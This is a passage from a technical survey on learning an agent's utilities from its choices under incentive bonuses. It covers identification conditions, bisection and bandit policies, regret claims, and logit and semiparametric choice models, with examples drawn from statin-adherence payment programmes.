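The direct proof uses the margin m, so it does not apply if the bonus range does not exceed the largest possible gap. Suppose the principal can offer bonuses between 0 and 1, and the agent prefers option 1 to option 2 by 1.5. No bonus can make up the difference, so the agent always takes option 1. An agent with a gap of 2 would do the same, so the principal could not distinguish the two agents with any amount of data.

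The choices still identify the gap between the favourite and any option less than W below it. To find this gap, the principal can put a low bonus on the favourite, slightly lower bonuses on the remaining options, and vary the bonus on the option in question until the agent switches. No offer makes the agent choose an option more than W below the favourite, so the principal can learn only that the gap is at least W.

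For the average statin patient, the threshold bonus was 0.483 dollars a week for the 60 per cent level and 1.690 dollars a week for the 90 per cent level. With bonuses of up to 1 dollar, the provider can identify the first threshold but learns only that the second is at least 1 dollar.

Econometricians have a similar condition for models in which choices also depend on unobserved terms. They often assume that some observed characteristic of an option, called a special covariate, can take any value, however large. *Identification of semiparametric discrete outcome models with bounded covariates* (2018) notes that this is unnecessary if the unobserved terms are themselves bounded, because the covariate then only has to cover their range. Here the bonus serves as the covariate, and the corresponding condition is W > D.

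The same paper shows that further assumptions can replace a wide range. In some models with several random coefficients, for example, assuming that one of them follows a normal distribution provides the information that an unbounded covariate would have given. Similarly, in the statin example, if the provider knows that the patient's utility has the form kδ − 4.07δ², with only k unknown, the gap of 0.483 determines that k is about 2.08. The formula then gives the threshold of 1.690 for the 90 per cent level, although the patient has never chosen it. But this threshold is only as reliable as the formula, which choices made under bonuses of up to 1 dollar cannot test at that level.

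Without such assumptions, the principal can only find ranges for the utilities. *Identification in Some Discrete Choice Models* (2023) recommends this approach when it is implausible that the covariates vary widely enough. It warns that an analyst's inequalities may not use all the information in the assumptions, which would make the resulting set larger than necessary. The basic model does not have this problem, because the consistent set contains exactly the utility vectors that would have produced every observed choice.

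In the borderline case where the range is exactly as wide as the largest gap, the choices still identify the gap, but slowly. With two options and W = D = 2, an agent with a gap of 2 never switches, while an agent with a gap of 1.9 switches when the worse option's bonus exceeds the other by more than 1.9. The bonuses differ in that direction by more than 2 − ε with probability ε²/8, since one must be near the top of the range and the other near the bottom. The error for an agent with a gap of 2 therefore falls only like 1/√N, so the quadratic rate in Proposition 4 is correct at a margin of zero. Widening the range to W = 3 makes an offer that separates gaps of 1.9 and 2 about nine times as likely, and one that separates gaps of 1.99 and 2 about ninety times as likely.

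### No known limit on the utilities

The principal uses D to choose a bonus range in advance. If it does not know how large the gaps might be, it cannot guarantee that any range is wide enough, because for any maximum bonus, some agent would have preferences strong enough to refuse it.

We can tell from the agent's choices that the range of bonuses was wide enough. Once the agent has chosen every option at least once, its choices bound every difference in utility without any assumed limit on the utilities, and no option's utility can be more than W, the width of the range, below the favourite's.

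The principal can check this with one offer per option, placing the highest bonus on that option and the lowest on all the others. If the agent refuses, the option's utility is at least W below the favourite's. The opening offers in Dogan and colleagues' policy take this form if the other bonuses are at the bottom of the range, so they also test the assumption about D. A refusal would show that the assumed limit was too low.

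After a refusal, the principal can double the range and try again. Starting from a maximum bonus of 1, it needs one doubling to reach a gap of 1.5 and ten to reach a gap of 1,000. If it can keep raising the bonuses, it can identify any finite utilities. But it cannot say in advance how many offers this will take, because the number depends on the unknown gap.

The principal also can never establish that an agent would refuse an option however large the bonus, because such an agent behaves exactly like one whose threshold is above the highest bonus offered so far.

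### Bonuses that vary too little

A principal that repeats a single offer learns nothing after the agent's first choice, apart from what exact ties may reveal.

Bonuses can also vary without providing any information. Raising every option's bonus by the same amount leaves the differences between bonuses unchanged. If a health programme raised its payments by 1 dollar each year at every level of adherence, decades of varied payments would in effect be a single offer.

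With only partial variation in the bonuses, the principal can't fully identify the utilities. Suppose options 2 and 3 always carry the same bonus, as they would if the provider paid one rate for any adherence above 40 per cent. The agent then never takes the worse of the two. The principal can learn which is better and how the better one compares with option 1, but it learns only that the worse one's utility is no higher than the better one's.

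However, the bonuses need not be independent or even random. The principal can vary the bonus on one option at a time, keeping the others at zero, to find the threshold above which the agent chooses that option. The difference between two options' thresholds is the difference between their utilities. *Incentivized Learning in Principal-Agent Bandit Games* (2024) finds each threshold by binary search, to within about 1/T after log₂ T offers.

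With random bonuses, the principal doesn't need to know where the thresholds are, because every interval of possible bonus differences eventually receives some offers, including the small intervals around each threshold. The direct proof also works for non-uniform distributions, with a smaller constant in the bound, as long as the bonuses are independent and their density stays above some positive number throughout the range. A distribution that leaves out part of the range may miss a threshold.

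### Bonuses on a coarse grid

Real payments often come in round amounts. If all bonuses are whole dollars, so are the differences between them. A patient who needs 10 cents to switch and one who needs 90 cents will then respond the same way to every offer, because both refuse zero or less and accept 1 dollar or more.

More generally, let the bonuses be multiples of a step h, and let their range exceed D by at least one step. With unlimited offers, the principal can narrow the difference between any two utilities to the interval between neighbouring multiples of h, but no further. Combining bounds from several pairs of options does not help, because adding multiples of h gives another multiple of h.

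For the agent with utilities (0, 0.4, −0.2) and bonuses in steps of 0.5, the choices show that s_2 is between 0 and 0.5 and that s_3 is between −0.5 and 0. They also show that s_2 exceeds s_3 by at least 0.5, which cuts the square of possible points (s_2, s_3) in half. The remaining points form the triangle with corners (0, −0.5), (0.5, −0.5) and (0.5, 0).

Utility differences that are exact multiples of h can be an exception. Suppose a patient needs exactly 1 dollar to switch, and sometimes accepts an offer of 1 dollar and sometimes refuses it. The principal learns from the acceptance that the gap is at most 1 dollar and from the refusal that it is at least 1 dollar, so it must be exactly 1 dollar. If the patient always accepts that offer or always refuses it, the principal can only narrow the gap to a range one dollar wide. Drawing bonuses from a continuous range avoids this problem because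 exact ties then have probability zero.

*Random Set Quantile Estimation of Partially Identified Discrete Response Models* (2026) describes a similar failure in econometric models of choice with random noise. The standard results for these models rely on at least one characteristic that varies continuously. Many characteristics that matter for policy are categorical, such as income bands, education levels and treatment assignments, and point identification may then fail. The paper also finds that a broad class of classical estimators behaves very differently when all the characteristics are discrete, so an analyst cannot assume that the usual estimator will still be approximately right.

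If the principal will only pay whole dollars, the uncertainty left by a coarse grid doesn't affect its decisions, because all the vectors left in the set predict the same choices under whole-dollar offers, apart from ties. The same is true of a narrow range, as long as the principal stays within it. The uncertainty matters if the principal wants to predict choices under finer or larger payments, or to know how strongly the agent prefers one option to another. For the coarse grid, a few offers at intermediate amounts would supply the missing information.

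## How many offers does it take, and are chosen bonuses better than random ones?

The bound from the direct proof is too loose to show how many offers the principal needs, but in simple cases the basic model gives the exact number. The counts below are original calculations unless a source is named.

### Randomising every bonus at once

Suppose an agent values one option at 0 and three others at 1, and the principal knows that no two of these values differ by more than D = 1. The principal draws each of the four bonuses independently and uniformly between 0 and W = 1.1, so the margin is 0.1.

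The agent takes the low option only if its bonus is more than 1 above each of the others. If that bonus is 1 + x, the other three must all be below x, which has probability (x/1.1)³. Adding this up over all values of x from 0 to 0.1 gives

0.1⁴ / (4 × 1.1⁴)

or about 1 in 58,600. At one offer a week, the agent would take the low option about once in eleven centuries.

The principal also learns from refusals, but informative ones are rare too. To rule out a gap of 0.9, the low option's bonus has to exceed the highest of the other three bonuses by 0.9 to 1, which happens about once in 3,900 offers. Ruling out a gap of 0.99 takes about 126,000 offers on average, and ruling out 0.999 takes about 1.4 million.

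The chance shrinks quickly as more options worth 1 join the menu.

| Number of options | Chance that the agent takes the low one |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 242 |
| 3 | 1 in 3,993 |
| 4 | 1 in 58,564 |
| 5 | 1 in 805,255 |
| 10 | 1 in 259 billion |

If one option is worth D less than all the others, the agent takes it with probability (1/n)(m/W)ⁿ, where n is the number of options, W is the width of the bonus range and m = W − D. A wider bonus range raises this probability. With D = 1 and bonuses between 0 and 2, it rises to 1 in 64 for four options. For ten options it is still only 1 in 10,240, because with any fixed range the probability falls exponentially as the number of options grows.

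The principal could widen the range of bonuses as the number of options grows. With ten options and bonuses up to 10, the chance is 1 in 29, but the agent collects a bonus of about 9 in a typical round, compared with about 1 under the narrow range. The theorem of Dogan and colleagues does not cover this case because it assumes a range less than twice D. Under that assumption, each additional option of this kind at least halves the chance.

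### Paying one option at a time

The direct proof uses offers with low bonuses on every option outside the pair being compared. Random draws produce such an offer only when all of those other options happen to get low bonuses, which becomes less likely as options are added. A principal that chooses the bonuses can set the irrelevant ones to zero.

Suppose it pays for one option only and draws the amount at random between 0 and W. After N offers, the amounts have cut the range into N + 1 pieces, and the answers show which piece contains the threshold bonus. The average piece has length W/(N + 1), but a long piece is more likely than a short one to contain the threshold, so the expected length of the right piece is about 2W/(N + 1). With W = 1.1, a precision of 0.001 takes about 2,200 offers. (For a threshold of exactly D, like that of the low option, the known limit closes the interval from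 above, and half as many are enough.)

Evenly spaced amounts would need somewhat fewer offers, about 1,000. Bisection needs far fewer because it uses each answer to choose the next amount. The principal starts with the interval from 0 to 1, offers 0.5, and then keeps offering the midpoint of the half that remains after each answer. Ten offers reduce the interval to a length of 1/1,024.

To find all the utilities, the principal makes one offer without bonuses to see which option is the favourite, then finds the threshold of each other option by bisection. With four options and ten offers per threshold, this takes 1 + 3 × 10 = 31 offers.

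| Design | Offers for the low option, to within 0.001 | Offers for all four options |
|---|---|---|
| All bonuses random | about 1.4 million | at least as many |
| One bonus at a time, random amount | up to about 2,200 | about 6,600 |
| One bonus at a time, bisection | 10 | 31 |

With ten options, bisection takes 91 offers. The exponential growth in the number of offers therefore comes from randomising all the bonuses together over a fixed range. Randomising the bonus on a single option is slow, but the number of offers it takes grows only in proportion to the number of options.

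Bisection's 31 offers are at most about twice as many as the best possible design would need in the worst case. With four options, each offer has four possible outcomes, so 15 offers can distinguish at most 4¹⁵ cases, or about a billion. Three thresholds, each located in one of 1,024 intervals, have the same number of combinations, so even a principal that already knew the favourite would need at least 15 offers in the worst case.

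The precision of 0.001 applies to the difference between each option and the favourite. The difference between two other options combines two thresholds, so its uncertainty can be up to twice as large. One more offer per option brings that uncertainty back to 0.001.

Unlike random offers, bisection requires the principal to see each answer before setting the next bonus. An analyst with a record of past payments therefore cannot use it, and neither can a health programme that has to fix a year's payments in advance. Bisection also requires every answer to be right. If the agent even once refuses a bonus it should have accepted, bisection discards the half of the interval that contains the threshold, and no later offer in the search can recover it.

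### Profit does not require every utility

A principal that only wants a profit can often stop sooner. In the earlier example with four options, the agent's utilities were (0, 4, 3, 6) and the options brought the principal (1, 8, 7, 2). Suppose the principal knows its own returns but not the agent's utilities. An offer without bonuses shows that the agent prefers option 4, which brings the principal 2 without any bonus. Option 1 brings only 1, so no bonus on it can be worthwhile and the principal doesn't need to find its threshold.

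The principal finds by bisection that the threshold of option 2 is about 2, which leaves a profit of almost 6. Option 3 brings 7, so it can beat this only if its threshold is below 1. The principal offers a bonus of 1 on option 3, and the agent refuses. This rough bound is enough to show that option 2 is more profitable, so the principal doesn't need to measure option 3's threshold accurately.

The principal's best option is the one with the largest sum of the principal's return and the agent's utility. The principal's profit from an option is its return minus the threshold bonus. This equals the sum minus the agent's highest utility, which is the same for every option. Here the sums are 1, 12, 10 and 8, and the agent's highest utility is 6, so option 2 is best and gives the principal a profit of 12 − 6 = 6.

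The example shows that the principal can sometimes find a profitable payment without learning how all the options compare. Dogan and colleagues argue that their problem does require learning this, so every option matters equally. That is true if the principal wants to predict the agent's choice under any bonuses.

The principal may not know its own returns either. For instance, a healthcare provider may not know how much money each level of adherence saves. The principal then faces a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a decision-maker repeatedly picks one of several options and sees only the return from the one it picked. It has to divide its rounds between exploring options that might be better and exploiting the one that looks best. Here the principal also has to pay the agent to make the pick, which complicates the problem.

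Researchers judge policies for this problem by the principal's regret. Regret is the total profit the principal loses over T rounds, compared with a principal that knows the agent's utilities and its own average returns, and so always pays just enough to get the best option.

### A policy that mixes random offers with estimates

Dogan and colleagues propose an epsilon-greedy policy, which usually exploits but explores at random with a small probability. After the opening offers, the policy makes a fully random offer in round t with probability L/t, or with certainty if t is at most L, where L is a number the principal chooses.

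In the other rounds, the policy picks any vector from the consistent set and calculates each option's threshold from it. It adds an allowance of 2β to each threshold and subtracts the total from the option's average return so far. It then offers the calculated bonus on the option with the highest result, and nothing on the others. The allowance depends on the number N of random offers made so far:

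β = √( log(N − 1) / (α(N − 1)) )

A threshold is the difference between two utilities. If each utility estimate is wrong by at most β, a bonus 2β above the estimated threshold is enough to make the agent accept.

The policy needs the constant α from the published refutation bound as an input, but the proof gives no value that works for every agent. The principal overpays in every exploiting round if it sets α too low, and if it sets α too high, the allowance may be too small and the agent may refuse.

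The direct proof gives an allowance that the principal can calculate, but it is far too large when the bonus range is narrow. In the example with one option at 0 and three at 1, the principal would need about 135,000 random offers before the allowance at 95 per cent confidence fell below 1, the largest possible threshold.

A simpler remedy, which requires no α, is to offer slightly more than the highest threshold that any vector in the consistent set implies for the chosen option.

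### The claimed regret

Dogan and colleagues state that the total regret of their policy over T rounds grows no faster than √(T log T). At that rate, the average loss per round would shrink toward zero. For example, going from 10,000 rounds to a million, 100 times as many, would multiply the total regret by only about 12.

However, their proof doesn't establish this rate, because it adds up the allowances as if every exploiting round contributed one more random offer. The random offers actually become rarer over time, and their total grows only like L log T. With L = 19, the policy makes about 105 random offers in 2,100 rounds and only about 220 in a million. Between these two horizons, the allowance falls by about a quarter, but in the proof it falls by a factor of sixteen.

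The policy adds the allowance to its bonus in every exploiting round, so the total overpayment grows almost in proportion to T. The policy as written therefore seems unable to reach the stated rate, however good its estimates are.

More exploration would fix this. The error of the estimate falls like 1/N, so a principal that knows its own returns could make about √T random offers and then use an allowance of about 1/√T. The loss from exploring and the total overpayment would then both grow like √T, apart from a logarithmic factor. But the constant multiplying √T would still grow exponentially with the number of options, because the exploratory offers randomise every bonus.

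### The statin simulation

Dogan and colleagues tested their policy on the simulated statin patients described earlier, who choose among four levels of adherence. Each patient stays in the programme for 2,100 weeks, from age 40 to age 80. The provider reviews adherence and sets new payments every week. Its returns are savings on later healthcare, which Dogan and colleagues calibrated with data from a large cohort study.

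The perceived benefit k has a standard deviation of about 13, so some patients expect the drug to harm them. By the utility formula, the average patient needs $1.69 a week to move to the highest level of adherence, while a patient whose k is one standard deviation below average needs about $12.55. The highest level is therefore not always best for the provider once it counts the payments.

The simulation used one sequence of ten patients, repeated ten times, and set L, the length of the initial phase of random offers, to 13, 19 or 26 weeks. Random offers continue at a falling rate after that phase, bringing the total over the full 2,100 weeks to roughly 75, 105 or 135, respectively.

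Raising L from 13 to 19 weeks reduced the provider's regret by about 71 per cent. Raising it further to 26 weeks made the results somewhat worse, because the extra random offers cost money. In most weeks the patients chose the level of adherence the provider was aiming for, and over time that level was increasingly the one that was truly best for the provider.

The simulation shows that the policy can work on a realistic menu, and that it performs much worse with too little exploration. The simulation is weaker evidence for a particular length of exploration, because all ten repetitions used the same ten patients. The large improvement from 13 to 19 weeks of exploration may depend heavily on those particular patients.

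It is also a weak test of the theoretical bound. The errors in the estimated utilities were much smaller than β, so Dogan and colleagues rescaled β before comparing it with them. One of their scaling factors was the 90th percentile of the ratio of the error to β. With that factor, the errors stay below the rescaled bound about 90 per cent of the time by construction. The comparison can therefore test only the bound's shape, which is fairly flat over the range of N in the simulation. With L = 19, β falls by about half between the end of the initial phase and the final week.

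Bisection would be much quicker for these patients if they always chose according to fixed utilities. Everyone within three standard deviations of the average has thresholds of at most 40 dollars a week. Twelve offers narrow a 40-dollar range to less than one cent, so the provider would know all three thresholds after 37 weeks. If it trusted the utility formula, it could calculate k from a single threshold and finish in 13 weeks.

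### Bisection followed by a standard bandit algorithm

In *Incentivized Learning in Principal-Agent Bandit Games*, Scheid and colleagues use the basic model, with all utilities between 0 and 1. Their algorithm learns the agent's thresholds before it starts learning the principal's own returns.

For each option in turn, the principal runs a binary search for the threshold, which takes ⌈log₂ T⌉ rounds. It then adds 1/T to the upper end of the remaining interval to avoid ties. This bonus is always enough to move the agent and exceeds the true threshold by at most 2/T, so even if the principal pays it in all T rounds, the total overpayment is at most 2.

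From then on, the principal knows what bonus will get the agent to choose any given option. It can use any ordinary bandit algorithm to decide which option to encourage in each remaining round, with the option's return minus the bonus as the reward. One common choice, upper confidence bound (UCB), picks the option with the highest plausible average reward, so it keeps trying options whose averages are still uncertain.

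Scheid and colleagues ran an experiment with five options and 10,000 rounds. The agent valued the options at (0.64, 0.99, 0.73, 0.61, 0.59), and their average returns to the principal were (0.30, 0.24, 0.88, 0.07, 0.65). Without bonuses, the agent takes option 2 and the principal gets 0.24 on average. The best policy is to offer the threshold bonus of 0.26 on option 3, which leaves the principal with 0.62 on average.

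To find that threshold, the principal offers 0.5, which the agent accepts, then 0.25, which it refuses, and then 0.375, which it accepts. The threshold now lies between 0.25 and 0.375. After 14 offers, the interval is 0.00006 wide. The search for all five options takes 70 rounds, or 0.7 per cent of all rounds. By the paper's theorem, bisection adds at most about 124 to the bandit algorithm's regret, while the best possible total profit is 6,200.

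Averaged over 100 runs, the regret nearly matched that of a UCB algorithm that knew all the thresholds from the start. The epsilon-greedy policy of Dogan and colleagues did much worse. Scheid and colleagues set α to 1 and tried twelve values of L between 30 and 10,000, and 500 worked best. With smaller values, the policy explored too little, and in some runs its regret grew in proportion to the number of rounds. With larger values, it spent too many rounds on random offers. Runs of 100,000 and a million rounds showed the same pattern.

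This comparison uses a single set of utilities, which the winning method's designers chose, but the numbers of offers explain much of the result. With L = 500, the epsilon-greedy policy makes about 2,000 random offers in 10,000 rounds, compared with 70 offers for bisection. At the end, the epsilon-greedy policy's allowance is still about 0.12, nearly half of the threshold it is meant to cover.

No other method can improve on bisection by much. A principal that already knew every threshold would still have to learn its own returns, and standard results on bandit problems show that its regret for a given set of options must grow at least like log T. The regret from bisection also grows only like log T. These results require the agent to know its own utilities. *Principal-Agent Bandit Games with Self-Interested and Exploratory Learning Agents* (2024) studies the same kind of game with agents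 that are still learning theirs.

### Options described by features

Bisecting every threshold becomes slow when there are thousands of options, and impossible when the menu changes from round to round. The principal can still learn the utilities if they depend on a few features. A provider might describe each treatment plan by its number of pills, its number of clinic visits and its risk of side effects, and assume the patient's utility is a weighted sum of the three. It then has to learn only three weights, which it can also use to predict the patient's utility for plans it has never offered.

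*Multidimensional Binary Search for Contextual Decision-Making* (Lobel, Paes Leme and Vladu, 2016) studies the underlying search problem. A hidden vector contains d weights. In each round, the searcher receives a new list of features, guesses their weighted sum, and learns only whether the guess was too high or too low. The aim is to minimize the number of guesses that are wrong by more than ε. One application is drug dosage. The right dose of some anticoagulants varies by up to a factor of ten between patients, and a doctor may observe only whether a dose was too high or too low.

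With one weight, this is ordinary bisection and takes about log(1/ε) guesses. With d weights, the features may arrive in an order that amounts to d separate bisections, so any method can be forced to make at least on the order of d log(1/(ε√d)) mistakes. The algorithm of Lobel and colleagues comes close to this minimum, with at most on the order of d log(d/ε) mistakes. An earlier method had a bound proportional to d² instead of d.

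The natural extension of bisection would be to cut the consistent set through its centre of gravity each time. Each cut removes at least 37 per cent of the volume, but a set with a small volume can still be long and thin. Cutting such a set lengthwise halves its volume but leaves the searcher just as uncertain along its length. Lobel and colleagues prove that always cutting through the centre of gravity can lead to a number of mistakes that grows like d² in the worst case.

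Their algorithm avoids this by keeping a list of directions in which the set is already narrow. Before each cut, it expands the set into a box along those directions and finds the centre of gravity of the expanded set. This prevents the algorithm from wasting cuts on those directions.

Scheid and colleagues apply this search to bonuses. Because the menu keeps changing, the principal may not know which option is currently the favourite, so a bonus on one option would not compare it with a known alternative. The principal therefore offers bonuses on two options at once. In the paper's model no two utilities differ by more than 2, so a bonus of 3 on one option and slightly more than 3 on another ensures that the agent takes one of the two. Its choice shows whether the difference between their utilities is larger than the difference between the bonuses. The principal runs this search only when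 the current menu involves a comparison that it can't yet predict to within 1/T. Otherwise, a bandit algorithm chooses an option and the principal offers the estimated threshold as the bonus on it.

These comparisons are expensive because each requires a bonus of at least 3. Scheid and colleagues prove that the principal needs at most 192 d log(dT) of them. With d = 5 features and T = 10,000 rounds, this limit is about 10,400, which is more than the number of rounds, so there is no guarantee that the principal will finish the comparisons in time. With a million rounds, it is about 14,800, or 1.5 per cent of the rounds. The true number may be much lower, but Scheid and colleagues did not test this version in an experiment. The exact centre of gravity is very hard to compute in many dimensions, and they judged that even the faster approximations would take significant work to implement.

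## What if the agent makes random errors?

Bisection and the consistent set are reliable only if the agent never errs. A single mistaken choice permanently rules out the true utilities, and later correct choices may then leave the consistent set empty. Even if the agent errs in only 2 per cent of offers, the chance of at least one mistake in 100 offers is about 87 per cent.

The principal can instead look at how often the agent takes each option. Suppose the agent takes the option with the largest total u_i + b_i + e_i, where e_i is a random error that the principal cannot see and that changes from offer to offer. The principal can learn more or less from these frequencies depending on what it can assume about the errors.

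### Logit choice

The most common assumption is that the errors come independently from one extreme-value distribution, a bell curve with a longer right tail. Daniel McFadden built the standard economic model of choice among several options on it in 1974. In his later survey, McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, recalls that a problem about the selection of highway routes prompted the work. The agent takes option i with probability

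P(i) = exp((u_i + b_i)/τ) / Σ_k exp((u_k + b_k)/τ)

where τ measures the randomness. By the variance formula in TFResource's *The Multinomial Logit Model*, the standard deviation of each error is about 1.28τ. As τ approaches zero, the agent behaves as in the basic model, and as τ grows, it comes to choose every option equally often.

Dividing the probabilities of two options and taking the logarithm gives the log-odds of i over j:

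log(P(i)/P(j)) = (u_i − u_j + b_i − b_j)/τ

Errors make choices without bonuses more informative than in the basic model, where the principal learns only the agent's favourite. An agent with utilities (0, 4, 3) and τ = 1 chooses the three options about 1.3, 72.1 and 26.5 per cent of the time. From these frequencies, the principal can infer the whole ranking and that the utility gap between options 2 and 1 is four thirds of the gap between options 3 and 1. But an agent with utilities (0, 8, 6) and τ = 2 chooses with the same frequencies, because without bonuses they depend only on the utility gaps divided by τ. Bierlaire points out in *Note on the scale parameter* that analysts commonly set the scale to 1, but that this does not mean it has no true value.

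Two bonus levels are enough to find both τ and the utility difference u_i − u_j. Suppose the agent chooses option i over j 27 per cent of the time without a bonus and 73 per cent of the time when i carries a bonus of 1. The bonus raises the log-odds from −1 to +1, an increase of 2, so 1/τ = 2 and τ = 0.5. Without a bonus the log-odds are (u_i − u_j)/τ = −1, so u_i − u_j = −0.5. An agent with a utility difference of −5 and τ = 5 would also choose i 27 per cent of the time without a bonus, but a bonus of 1 would raise this only to 31 per cent.

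The calculation works with any two bonus levels, even if both are far below the gap, provided the agent values the bonus at its face amount. This is possible because the logit formula determines the choice frequencies at bonuses the principal hasn't tried.

### The cost of noise

Two bonus levels are enough for identification, but a precise estimate can take many offers. McFadden describes a method, proposed by Berkson in 1944, that turns the observed frequencies into log-odds and fits a straight line to them. With 100 offers at each of the two levels in the example, the estimated gap has a standard error of about 0.08, so a 95 per cent interval extends about 0.16 to either side. The error falls like 1/√N, so narrowing that margin to 0.001 would take about 5 million offers. With bonuses of 0 and 0.1 instead of 0 and 1, the log-odds would rise by only 0.2. After 100 offers at each level, the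 standard error of that rise would be about 0.31, so the principal could not be confident that the bonus had any effect.

Repeating each offer and following the majority answer only partly fixes bisection, because offers near the threshold need many repetitions. When τ is 0.5 and the offer is 0.05 above the threshold, the agent accepts 52.5 per cent of the time. The principal then needs about 1,100 repetitions for the majority to be right with 95 per cent probability.

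If every bonus is random and no offer repeats, the principal can estimate the utilities and τ by finding the values that make the observed choices most probable. McFadden notes that the logarithm of this probability is strictly concave in the logit model, so it has a single peak that a computer can find reliably. An observed choice that is unlikely under a candidate set of utilities counts against that set but does not rule it out.

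Errors also change what a threshold bonus achieves. The average statin patient needs 0.483 dollars a week to become indifferent between the 25 and 60 per cent levels of adherence. If that patient errs with τ = 0.5, this bonus raises how often they choose the 60 per cent level from 18 to only 36 per cent of the time, the same as for the 25 per cent level. The provider would have to pay about 1.86 dollars a week for the patient to choose the 60 per cent level nine times out of ten.

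### What the logit formula rules out

The log-odds of i over j do not depend on any third option, a property economists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives. *An axiomatic foundation of conditional logit* (Breitmoser, 2020) derives the logit formula from this property and three other invariance assumptions: translation invariance, presentation independence and context independence. If the agent chooses every option with positive probability, the four assumptions are necessary and sufficient for logit choice.

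The assumption fails when some options are close substitutes. Suppose a patient takes no pill, brand A or brand B a third of the time each, and the two brands are nearly identical. A bonus on brand B would mostly draw the patient away from brand A and barely change how often they take no pill. Under logit, however, a bonus that doubles brand B's odds against each alternative would lower the frequency of taking no pill from 33 to 25 per cent. Hausman and Wise (1978), in *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice*, call the assumption quite unrealistic in many situations and propose a model in which the errors of similar options can be correlated. The principal can test the assumption by varying the bonus on brand B alone and checking whether the odds between the other two options stay the same.

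### Finding the gap from the median

The principal doesn't need the logit formula if it only wants the gap between two options' utilities. Let b = b_2 − b_1 be the difference between their bonuses. The agent takes option 2 if u_2 − u_1 + b + e is positive, where e is now the difference between the two errors. Suppose e is as likely to be positive as negative at every b (its median is zero). Then the agent takes option 2 more than half the time exactly when u_2 − u_1 + b is positive, so the bonus difference at which it takes the two options equally often is u_1 − u_2.

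*Maximum score estimation of the stochastic utility model of choice* (Manski, 1975) uses this idea. Its estimator picks the utilities that correctly predict as many choices as possible, whereas the consistent set contains only utilities that predict every choice correctly. *Semiparametric analysis of discrete response* (Manski, 1985) generalised the method and completed the proof that it converges to the true values. With more than two options, finding that the agent chooses two of them equally often still reveals the gap between their utilities if the errors are independent and have the same distribution for every option.

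Unlike logit, the median condition allows the spread of the errors to change with the bonus. Suppose u_2 − u_1 is −0.5, and a large bonus on option 2 makes the agent's choices more erratic, so that τ is 0.5 without a bonus and 2 at a bonus of 1. The log-odds of choosing option 2 are then −1 and 0.25. A principal that assumes τ is constant will conclude from these two bonuses that τ is 0.8 and the difference is −0.8, however many times it repeats the offers. Offers around 0.5 would show that the agent chooses the options equally often at a bonus of 0.5, so the difference is −0.5.

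Manski and Thompson (1985), in *Operational Characteristics of Maximum Score Estimation*, examined this problem with simulated samples of 25 to 400 observations, running 1,000 trials per experiment. In one design, the spread of the errors grew so quickly with the observed characteristic that the probability of a positive response first rose and then fell back toward one half. The bias of the logit estimates varied substantially with the form of the errors, and in finite samples it was very close to the bias that would remain with unlimited data.

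The median condition can also fail if the errors favour one option. Suppose the agent follows logit with τ = 0.5 and a threshold of 0.5, but forgets the higher level of adherence in 20 per cent of the weeks in which it would otherwise have chosen it. Its acceptance rate then reaches one half only at a bonus of about 0.76.

The bonus range must include the point where the two frequencies are equal. Otherwise the principal learns only a bound on the threshold. If the principal tests just a few bonus levels, they learn only an interval containing the threshold, as in the basic model.

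The weaker assumption also slows learning. *Asymptotics for maximum score method under general conditions* (Seo and Otsu, 2014) cites a result by Kim and Pollard that the error of the maximum score estimator shrinks in proportion to one over the cube root of the number of observations. A thousand times as many offers therefore reduce the error to a tenth, compared with about a thirtieth under logit.

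### Averages need a wider bonus range

A provider that budgets for many weeks may want the average bonus the patient needs, which can differ from the median. Arthur Lewbel's special regressor method, published in the *Journal of Econometrics* in 2000, finds averages without assuming a shape for the errors. The special regressor is a variable that shifts the choice by a known amount, in this case the bonus difference b. For each offer, the principal calculates

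(y − 1[b > 0]) / f(b)

where y is 1 if the agent takes option 2 and 0 otherwise, 1[b > 0] is 1 if b is positive and 0 otherwise, and f(b) is the density with which the principal draws b. The average of these numbers converges to the average of u_2 − u_1 + e.

For example, let u_2 − u_1 be −0.5 and let the errors be uniform between −1 and 1. The bonus the agent needs to take option 2 then varies from week to week between −0.5 and 1.5. A negative value means that the agent would take option 2 even with a bonus on option 1. The principal draws b uniformly between −2 and 2, so f(b) is 1/4. In 640 offers, the agent will on average take option 2 10 times when b is negative and refuse it 90 times when b is positive. Each of these choices counts as +4 and each of these refusals as −4. All other choices count as zero. The average is (40 − 360)/640 = −0.5, which equals u_2 − u_1.

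*Identification and information in monotone binary models* (Magnac and Maurin, 2007) sets out the three conditions that Lewbel's method needs. The error must be independent of the special regressor, given the other observed characteristics. The range of the special regressor must cover the whole spread of gap plus error. The error must also be uncorrelated with the other variables used for the estimate, which here means only that it averages zero. The paper proves that the range condition holds only if the probability of acceptance rises from 0 to 1, so the principal can check it in the data.

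If the range of bonuses is too short, the average is no longer identified. With b between −1 and 1 in the example, the formula gives −0.44 instead of −0.5. At b = 1, the agent still refuses a quarter of the time, and the data don't show how much more it would have needed in those weeks. If it would have needed 0.25 more on average, the true average is −0.5. If it would have needed 10 more, the true average is about −2.9. Magnac and Maurin show that without a further assumption, no finite interval contains all the averages that fit the data. The median is still identified, because the agent's acceptance rate still passes one half at b = 0.5.

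A known limit on the agent's needs would again confine the average to a range. If the provider knows that the patient never needs more than 2 dollars, the average must lie between −0.69 and −0.44. Magnac and Maurin instead assume that the parts of the distribution beyond the two ends of the range of b balance each other. In the example, drawing b between −0.25 and 1.25 would cut off equal parts at both ends, and the formula would again give −0.5. But the provider cannot tell from the data whether the unseen parts balance.

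Even a very wide range of bonuses may not give precise estimates. If the errors have no upper limit, the principal must sometimes offer very large bonuses, and because the formula divides by f(b), each surprising answer to a rare offer gets an enormous weight. *Semiparametric Identification and Fisher Information* (2016) reports that Khan and Tamer used average willingness to pay as an example of irregular identification, in which estimates converge more slowly than 1/√N. In *Endogenous Variables in Binary Choice Models* (2017), Bontemps and Nauges confirm with simulated data that a wide range is crucial to Lewbel's method, and warn against carelessly trimming extreme observations.

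Researchers who run surveys can set the range themselves. *Estimating features of a distribution from binomial data* (Lewbel, McFadden and Linton, 2011) applies related methods to contingent valuation, in which respondents say whether they would support a public measure at a stated cost. The researcher chooses the costs, just as the principal chooses the bonuses. Magnac and Maurin prove that even when the researcher knows the true distribution of the costs, the formula gives more precise results with a density estimated from the actual draws.

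### Bonuses that respond to the agent

The agent's errors must be unrelated to the bonuses, which gives the principal a second reason to randomise them, besides covering the range. A provider might offer larger bonuses in weeks when a patient seems reluctant. These bonuses would then coincide with errors that push the patient toward refusal, and would seem less effective than they are.

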